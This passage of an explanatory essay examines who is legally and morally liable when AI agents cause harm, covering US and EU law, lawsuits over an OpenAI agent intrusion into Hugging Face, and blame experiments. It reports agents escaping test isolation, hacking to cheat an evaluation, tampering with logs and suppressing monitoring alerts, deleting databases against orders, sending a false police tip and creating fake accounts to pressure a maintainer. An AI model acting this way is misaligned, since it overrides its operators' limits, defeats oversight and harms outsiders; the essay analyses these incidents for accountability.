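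CFAA claims over most mishaps face two further obstacles. The operator has usually given the agent access, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to obtain information does not break the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. PocketOS's agent, for example, used a valid token on PocketOS's own account. The CFAA also bars civil claims for negligent software design, which is close to what most victims would allege against a developer.

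Access to someone else's website is different. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon with customers' passwords and, Amazon alleged, continued after Amazon told the company to stop. Alston & Bird report that the judge focused on Amazon's withdrawal of permission rather than on who directed each visit, and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. A hotel site that expressly banned a booking agent might have a similar claim against the company running it.

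### Ohm's proposal

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed the problem of intent before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He argued that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published accounts, they would read something like an indictment with a confession. But prosecution is difficult because a company commits most crimes through its people, and Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that an AI is not an employee and cannot supply a guilty mind.

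Courts or legislators could decide to judge an agent's acts as if a human had done them. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and warns that judges and jurors might struggle with it because agents can do things very hard for a person. The comparison is manageable in the PocketOS case, since a human contractor could have found the token and deleted the volume, but it is harder for an agent that sends thousands of messages in a minute.

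Ohm told the senators that state negligence and product liability law, and the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, could apply to AI companies. But he expected years of confusing case law and asked for clearer statutes. Among other things, he suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. This change could help a victim whose data an agent stole or destroyed during a break-in, but probably not an operator whose own agent deleted the wrong folder.

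He also proposed strict liability. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes it as covering physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, while LaCasse mentions only serious injury and death linked to a cyber incident. Neither version would cover PocketOS's database, Grigorev's coursework or Gupta's files. Under the broader version, a water company might recover if an agent deleted the data that controlled its pumps, provided the statute counted lost data as damage, which Congress could ensure by borrowing the CFAA's definition.

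Courts can impose strict liability for some dangerous activities without a new statute. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays risky however carefully it is done, and Weil has compared its development to keeping wild animals. Whatever its merits for catastrophic risks, the doctrine suits agent mishaps badly because it mainly concerns physical harm from uncommon activities, and office workers now use agents for tasks such as tidying folders.

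Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further than Ohm by making developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue. It would help the hotel guest only if "harm" included a purely financial loss. Hawley's own bill with Senator Chris Murphy is mainly about hacking.

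### Three victims

Suppose a flaw in one model harms three parties through three different products. A startup leaves an access token where its agent can find it and loses its booking database, at a cost of $200,000. A consumer loses ten years of family photographs when an agent wipes his home folder. A stranger loses her hotel room to someone else's booking agent and pays $150 more for another.

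| Route to the developer | Startup | Consumer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails unless data counts as property; the exposed token reduces or bars the award | Fails unless data counts as property | Probably fails because her loss is purely financial |
| US product liability | Same problem, and it must prove a defect | Same problem, and he must prove a defect | Fails for the same reason |
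| EU directive | Fails because it is a company and used the data for work | Can succeed if the model was defective and he has no free backup | Fails because an extra hotel bill is not damage |
| US hacking law | Fails because the developer did not intend any unauthorised access | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |

The startup has lost the most, but it can recover from the developer only if a US court treats its data as property. Even then, the exposed token could reduce or bar the award. The startup would probably do better to claim against the application maker or cloud provider under its contracts with them, as far as the terms allow.

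The consumer has a good claim in Europe but may not receive much. Family photographs have almost no market value, so unless his country's law compensates distress, he might receive little more than the cost of a data-recovery service. In the US, that cost could easily be less than a lawyer's fee.

The stranger would have a stronger claim against the developer if the same error had cancelled a dialysis appointment and put her in hospital, even though the developer would have trained the same model with the same care. Because she would have a bodily injury, the economic-loss rule would no longer bar her claim in the US, and the EU directive would cover her if the model was defective. Ohm's strict liability might cover her too.

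## What changes when the developer runs the agent itself?

The startup, the consumer and the stranger all struggle to recover damages from the developer, partly because somebody else chose to use the agent. When a developer tests a model or uses it in its own business, it is also the operator. It writes the instructions, sets the permissions and keeps the logs, so it has no customer to blame for an exposed token. The victim is usually an outsider who never accepted the developer's terms, so the $120 cap doesn't apply. This leaves little dispute over who is responsible. The remaining questions are whether the company took reasonable care and told the truth about its precautions.

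Incidents involving agents that developers run themselves are a poor guide to how often customers' agents go wrong. Developers test unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards switched off, on tasks designed to measure how much damage a model could do. An agent told to break into a simulated network can harm someone with a smaller departure from its instructions than an agent told to rename a folder.

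### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while testing how well an experimental model could hack, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Liu reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

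The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July. It let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report and OpenAI's technical report both came out on 26 August.

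The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that they were after the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs, and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of that effort. METR relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave things out. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score and had no particular aim of harming it.

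The intrusion was a mishap, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. But OpenAI had told its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a hammer therefore fits this case better than the PocketOS case.

### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as PocketOS's agent did when its login failed.

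In one of these actions, in July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. In another case, Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that the fund and three other nonprofits brought against five developers.

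Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, sent the tip. A rule that applied to everything a frontier developer runs would have covered it, but one limited to the most capable models might not have.

Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### A British test of Anthropic's model

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that later tested GPT-6 Astra, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained the project. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

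In this case the developer and the operator were different organisations, as at PocketOS. Anthropic had trained a model that would deceive a stranger, and the institute had run it with a live connection. If the maintainer had lost money, Anthropic and the institute could each have blamed the other.

The institute then replayed the scenario to learn more about the model's part in it. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful. This fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 internally represented some of its actions as transgressive while taking them. In the institute's test of Astra, by contrast, an explicit ban on using the internet nearly eliminated attacks. The models and tasks were different, but an explicit ban may work better than a fact from which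 the model has to draw its own conclusion.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so the institute's result may overstate the improvement.

Anthropic criticized its own model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute put its own initials in the title of its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, so it treated the incident as its own while looking for the cause in the model. That seems about right, because an operator is responsible for connecting a hacking test to the internet and a developer is responsible for a model that creates fake accounts to bully someone.

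OpenAI had nobody to share the blame with. It acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and it promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring, which amounts to an admission that the old ones were inadequate. But its spokesperson described the problem as "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", which makes it sound like a property of the technology. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained little about the company's decision-making and safety culture. Only OpenAI can answer for those, and they are the subject of the lawsuits.

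### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

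The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its main allegations are:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it builds into its released models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
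- It assured the public that it tested models in secure conditions under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has admitted that its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so the dispute is mostly about what the company knew beforehand and what it told people.

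California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, or about a third. The gap looks bad, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been harmless or still under investigation. The count is also far below the tens of thousands of possible cases that AI companies were reported to be examining in September, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A possible case can be anything that a company's monitoring flags for a closer look. The complaint's account of the admission does not give the number of test runs, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the 80 incidents.

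Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it improperly obtained and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can instead count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum.

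The order to change practices is probably the more important request. It would impose duties on OpenAI in advance because of how the company develops models, much as a frontier-developer rule would. But a judge would write the order, and it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement listing steps it had taken since July, such as publishing the two reports, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation of obstruction. The statement does not address the figure of 80.

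Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. If agents can do that, a company may undercount its own incidents even when it is candid.

### The nonprofits' lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had already sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

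The word "knowingly" raises the same problem of intent as the federal hacking law. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's supporting allegation that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. If that is right, OpenAI resumed the tests knowing that agents had misused one system. That still would not prove that anyone expected them to enter Hugging Face.

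LASST also relies on California's AB 316, arguing that OpenAI is "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". AB 316 can stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST still has to prove what OpenAI's people knew. The law covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action.

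LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to counter a threat to its mission can count as an injury, as long as the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably argue that briefings by a group of litigators come close to such preparation. Bonta, as attorney general, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything.

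LASST is seeking an injunction rather than money. Its proposed order would cover unauthorised access through AI agents that OpenAI and its foundation "develop, deploy, modify, or use", so it could in principle apply to agents that customers run. Even then, the knowledge requirement would exclude most mishaps.

The suit filed on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX shares some of LASST's lawyers and also uses the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite the false police tip, an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The developers' own agents caused all three incidents, unlike the mishap at PocketOS.

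### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Citing other outlets, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) adds that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and was looking into unfair or deceptive acts. The agency could formally demand information, and it planned to ask METR for information too.

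The FTC has not announced a finding of wrongdoing or described the conduct it is investigating. It could be looking at break-ins during testing, products already on sale, or both. Any penalties may be a long way off, because the agency usually has to obtain an order after a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive acts, and can fine the company only if it breaks that order.

### Would the same claims work after an ordinary mishap?

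If California had tried to use these theories against Anthropic after the PocketOS deletion, it would have avoided some of the obstacles that defeat private claims. The economic-loss rule does not matter to a plaintiff who wants penalties or an injunction instead of compensation, and the arbitration clauses and liability caps that customers accept do not bind an attorney general.

The computer crime claim would fail for much the same reasons as a federal hacking claim. LASST's argument that one company is both developer and deployer would not apply to Anthropic or PocketOS. If the agent had accessed a stranger's system instead, the operator would be the more natural defendant, but the operator could probably deny knowing about the access.

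A public nuisance claim would be difficult too. A deletion that hurts one company and its customers does not interfere with a right the whole community shares. A flaw that wiped thousands of home folders would look more public, but each folder would still be a private loss. Control is another obstacle, since Anthropic was not running the agent. Courts disagree about how much control matters. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint they had long since stopped controlling, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

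A Florida case may help settle how this applies to AI. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including public nuisance, negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office calls ChatGPT itself a dangerous public nuisance. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for public nuisance over a product its customers use, even if it didn't run the model itself. But the alleged harms include addiction among minors, which looks much more like a public health problem than a lost database does.

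Deception claims would transfer best, because they depend on what a company told people, not on who ran the agent. A single failure, such as Operator's purchase of Fowler's eggs, does not make a promise deceptive. But if a developer advertised that its agent always asks before buying, while its own tests showed unauthorised transactions in several per cent of difficult tasks, a state could argue that the claim was likely to mislead buyers. California would not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

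This gives developers a reason to be accurate about their models, but not necessarily to improve them. A company that promised little and published its failure rates would have a good defence against a deception claim, however high the rates were. In the PocketOS incident, it was Cursor that had advertised guardrails, so such a claim would probably start with Cursor.

The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, which fits the case of the million operators who each lose a few hundred pounds a year to a flaw that none of them would sue over. The developer's best defence would be that the operators could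 have avoided the loss with narrower permissions or a backup. It could not use that defence against the stranger whose hotel room disappeared, and OpenAI cannot use it against the owners of the five Hugging Face datasets.

Proof would also be harder to gather in the PocketOS case, because investigators would have to collect the instructions, permissions and agent logs from PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic. OpenAI held all of that material for the Hugging Face attack, so METR could reconstruct much of the attack in six days at one company.

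## Whom do people blame?

Courts divide responsibility for a mishap according to legal rules, but jurors and voters also rely on their own sense of who is to blame. Psychologists study that sense by giving people a short story in which an AI system causes harm and asking them to rate how much each party is to blame. In the most relevant experiments so far, people blamed the AI more than its user if the AI had chosen the harmful act, and they blamed a careless developer most.

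### Who chose the harmful act?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with paid participants from the UK and the US. The experiments used a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after talking to a user named Henry Brown, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

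About 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In the last, he merely mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself both to seek money and to steal it. Later experiments added a developer or split the AI into two parts. The average blame ratings were:

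| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI chooses to hack, story splits it in two | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (agentic tool) | not in story |

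People shifted blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method. The effects were large, with the user's blame rating falling by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) and the AI's rising by about 0.9. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Ordinary agents already choose their own methods, so people may judge a coding assistant that deletes a database much as they would judge a far more independent AI.

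Oddly, Brown got an average blame rating of 49 even though he had asked for nothing. People disagreed a lot about how much to blame him. The standard deviation was 35, compared with 29 if they had picked numbers at random from the scale, so many of them must have blamed him either very little or a great deal.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, which is 20 points higher than they rated the AI's when it made the same choice. They rated the AI's blame for making the request at 26, about half of Brown's rating for making it. Participants blamed the human more than the AI in both roles, so an operator probably can't escape blame just by showing that the agent made the decision.

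### Adding a developer to the story

In the story with the skipped tests, experts conclude that the failure was foreseeable with proper testing. Brown also behaves a little worse than before, leaving the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping. The blame assigned to him still fell from 50 to 36.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces blame on the user but not on the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. The user's ratings of 50 and 36 come from separate experiments, and participants in the later one were almost nine years older on average. The drop in the user's rating was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI's rating also dropped, by about five points, and a direct test found no clear difference between the two drops.

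More importantly, none of the stories includes a careful developer, so the rating of 82 may reflect disapproval of skipped tests more than a belief that developers should answer for whatever their models do. Respondents judged a developer that knew about a danger about as harshly as one that failed to look for it. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer released the system to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks. That developer's rating was 78, not significantly different from 82.

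OpenAI was in a somewhat similar position with GPT-5.6, since it had documented the model's destructive tendencies before users lost their home folders. But it had also published its findings, and people might be more lenient towards a company that did so.

The experiment that splits the AI in two is relevant to how people might divide blame between a developer and an application maker. A language model interprets Brown's request and plans the hack, and an "agentic tool" with access to the accounts makes the transfers. Participants blamed the tool slightly more, by about 0.3 standard deviations. In a real agent the model chooses the actions, so people may put more blame on the part that decides less. That would help a developer like Anthropic and hurt an application maker like Cursor. However, the story doesn't mention any companies, and participants blamed both parts far more than Brown.

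These ratings do not have to add up to 100, and in the story with the skipped tests they add up to more than 180. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, had already found that students' responsibility ratings for operators, developers and AI added up to more than 100%. When a jury divides damages, however, the shares must add up to 100%. If we scale down the ratings from the skipped-tests story to fit, the developer gets about 44%, the AI 37% and Brown 19%. Nobody can collect damages from an AI, and participants were not asked who should pay its share.

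### When people blame themselves

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a team of either two people or a person and an AI that processes bank loans. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story does not reveal which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

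The human got roughly 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI, an effect of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. This held even when participants imagined being the human. In one experiment they gave themselves 48 points when working with a colleague and 59 when working with an AI. Results were similar for serious mistakes, such as falsified financial records, and minor ones, such as wrong file numbers.

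Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose, and so assume the human was in charge. In the experiment that measured this, perceived freedom accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points. That is a statistical estimate, since the researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had. The results would be more convincing if they had registered their analysis plans in advance.

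The two sets of experiments are compatible if people blame whoever they think had a choice. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had decided to hack the bank. Nyilasy and colleagues did not say who had made the decision, and their participants assumed a human had. News reports of mishaps can also differ on who made the choice. The Financial Times's sources said Amazon's agent Kiro chose to delete an environment, whereas Amazon called the outage user error. Readers of the first account would probably blame the AI more than readers of the second.

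The blame scale in the loan experiments also ran only from one teammate to the other, so people could not use it to blame the AI's developer or the bank that paired the teammates. Still, Grigorev and Yue both blamed themselves for their losses, even though Yue's agent had gone against her instruction to wait.

### Earlier experiments

In 2024 Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues published two experiments with 911 people, who used an AI app to help them identify mushrooms and then imagined that its mistake had poisoned a friend. In the second experiment, participants blamed themselves and the app about equally and the developers less. The app gave bad advice but did not act on its own, since a person picked and served the mushroom. That may be why the developers received less blame than in the bank story, and it may also have helped that they had made no obvious mistake.

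People who blamed the app more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), while blame for the app was unrelated to self-blame. So at least some of the blame people put on "the AI" may carry over to the company behind it.

Results from other settings vary. Carro and Lagnado review studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision, and judged AI and humans about equally in healthcare. A finding about blame for a hacked bank may therefore not apply to a deleted database.

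### What the stories leave out

The bank story opens with investigators confirming what happened, but after a real mishap the companies dispute the facts, as Railway did with PocketOS. Participants in the bank experiments earned less than £1 each and had nothing to lose, and no company's lawyer or spokesperson tried to change their minds. The story also leaves out permissions and backups, which dominated the argument about PocketOS.

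People who blame a developer also don't necessarily want regulation. Someone who rates a developer's blame at 82 out of 100 might want a lawsuit, a refund, a new law or nothing at all. Mara and colleagues cite research in which people who assigned more blame also supported punishment more. But none of these experiments measured support for imposing duties on every frontier developer before a disaster, which is different from punishing one company afterward.

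### The argument over PocketOS

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were part of its design and affected every customer with live data on the service. He stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could tell him that he should have used a better one. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also described his set-up as "effectively an industry standard". Railway's Jake Cooper first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later shifted more of the blame to Crane's side by calling the agent a "rogue customer AI".

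Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, comes closest to blaming the developer in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*. He thinks people who blame users are "half" right, since Crane should have kept separate backups, but argues that nobody should trust agents that can't reliably follow their own rules. He criticizes Anthropic's marketing as well as its model, accusing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of overselling what coding agents can do without experienced engineers.

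Programmers on the forum Hacker News mostly blamed Crane. One wrote, "The blame is entirely on the author." Others asked why he had no recent backup elsewhere, or why he hadn't checked what the token could do. A smaller group blamed Railway, and one of them called its poorly scoped permissions "the root cause". Only a few brought up the model. One found it strange that Crane had hardly mentioned Opus, which had issued the command. Another defended PocketOS as a small business and argued that vendors who charge to connect AI to customers' systems must protect them from disaster.

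These readers were much harder on the operator than Carro and Lagnado's participants were on Brown. They know what a careful engineer would have done, so they could list precautions that Crane had missed. Many also know that a written rule doesn't physically stop an agent, so they see a broken rule mostly as a sign that the operator was naive to rely on it. The wider public may see it as disobedience by the AI. Forum comments can't settle this, because people choose whether to post and nobody has checked whether commenters resemble the wider public.

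### Polls on who should answer

In polls, consumers put more of the responsibility on AI companies. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online retailers, surveyed 2,000 shoppers in the US and the UK in early 2026, according to Forkast. Chain Store Age reports that when asked who should be responsible for unauthorised or erroneous purchases by AI, 50.8% chose the AI platform, 23.2% the retailer or brand, and 18.7% themselves. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, by the market-research firm Forrester, also found that consumers expect the AI platform to answer for a wrong purchase.

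The law does not match these expectations. The woman whose agent bought forty plane tickets would probably have to pay for them, but fewer than one in five of the shoppers Riskified surveyed would accept responsibility for such a purchase. They may have blamed others more readily than participants in the loan experiments did because the survey let them choose a company as the responsible party.

Riskified's result needs some caution. Its clients are retailers, who would like the AI platform to take responsibility. "Unauthorised" purchases could include fraud by criminals as well as mistakes by agents. Fifty-five percent of the shoppers were uncomfortable letting an agent buy things, so many were judging a product they did not want. The published results do not show that the sample was representative.

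"AI platform" is also ambiguous. OpenAI both trains the models behind its shopping agent, Dots, and sells the product, so a shopper who blames OpenAI could be blaming it as developer, as application maker or as both. HackerNoon's poll *When an AI System Makes a Harmful Error* has the same problem. Of its 258 voters, 33% chose "the company that developed and sold the AI" and 21% chose whoever used it. The poll is also weak evidence about the public because its voters were self-selected readers of a technology site.

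Nobody seems to have published a representative poll on who should be held responsible for an agent's error, let alone one that distinguishes the developer from the application maker. Such a poll could easily have half the respondents read about an agent that deleted data with carelessly set permissions, and the other half about an agent that deleted data though its operator had set it up correctly. If both groups blamed the developer equally, better permissions would do little to protect developers from public anger.

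### What pushes blame towards the developer?

People probably blame the user less when an agent disobeys an instruction. In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, the user's blame fell sharply when he had not asked for the harmful act. It would presumably fall further if he had forbidden the act, though they did not test that. Lemkin accepted that Replit's agent was a tool with flaws, but asked how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database" (Fortune, 2025). His complaint was against Replit, which made the application. People would blame the model's developer only if they believed that the model caused the disobedience. Experts may still blame the operator, as Yue's self-blame and the programmers' reaction show.

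A victim with no control over the agent is harder to blame. Crane wrote that the failure had cascaded down to people "who had no idea any of it was possible". Critics faulted his backups and permissions, but they could hardly fault the rental firms. The firms' innocence does not by itself lead people to blame the developer, because they can blame PocketOS instead. The bank's clients are blameless in every version of the bank story, yet participants blamed Brown most when he had ordered the hack.

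How often the same error recurs should matter more, although none of these experiments varied it. One deleted database suggests a careless operator, but if the same loss occurs at a hundred companies with different products, the likelier cause is the model they share. People can draw that conclusion only if someone connects the cases, as OpenAI did when it confirmed that GPT-5.6 had wiped several users' home folders.

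In the best experimental evidence, participants blamed the developer heavily when it had skipped safety tests or released a system it knew to be dangerous. A mishap is therefore most likely to turn people against a developer if an investigation, a lawsuit or a leaked document shows that the company could have prevented it.

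## Are such mishaps vivid enough to move the public?

A mishap can turn people against a developer only if they hear about it and remember it. The public never hears about most deleted databases, or soon forgets them. Even the Hugging Face intrusion, which was in the news for weeks, barely changed the average answers to the main polling questions. The intrusion probably mattered more as a reason for politicians to act.

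### Why some accidents cause alarm

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn which ones get an issue onto the political agenda. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly uncommon, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for about 14 years, but it passed a law the next year.

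Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences in their ratings. People dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once and threatens those who did not choose it. They also worry about hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths per year.

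Slovic also argued that accidents have "signal value", the degree to which people take them as a sign of worse to come. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause far more lasting alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because everyone understands trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody but brought tighter rules and heavy costs for the whole industry. Agent mishaps could also have high signal value, even though they do little damage, because they involve a technology most people don't understand.

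### Four cases

The table rates three hypothetical mishaps and the Hugging Face intrusion. In the first, an agent deletes a company's database and the company restores it from a backup. In the second, an agent empties a pensioner's bank account by paying the wrong bills. In the third, a flaw in a popular shopping agent overcharges a million people by $20 each over a month. A rating of 0 means a poor fit, 1 a partial fit and 2 a good fit. The ratings are rough judgements, so only large differences between the totals mean much.

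| Criterion | Company database | Drained account | Million small errors | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncommon | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentrated on a place or community | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public and officials learn together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (out of 14) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

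A deleted database that is later restored is the mishap least likely to move the public. The company chose to use the agent, so its loss looks like an ordinary business risk, and the backup undoes most of the harm. Readers also know that computers sometimes lose data. In the PocketOS case, the most newsworthy victims were probably the rental firms' customers, but a missing car booking is an inconvenience that few people dread.

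The pensioner whose bank account is emptied gets more sympathy, and many readers can imagine being in his place. But criminals empty bank accounts every day, and legislators rarely hear about one household's loss. The nearest well-documented case is still Fowler's, in which an AI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his approval.

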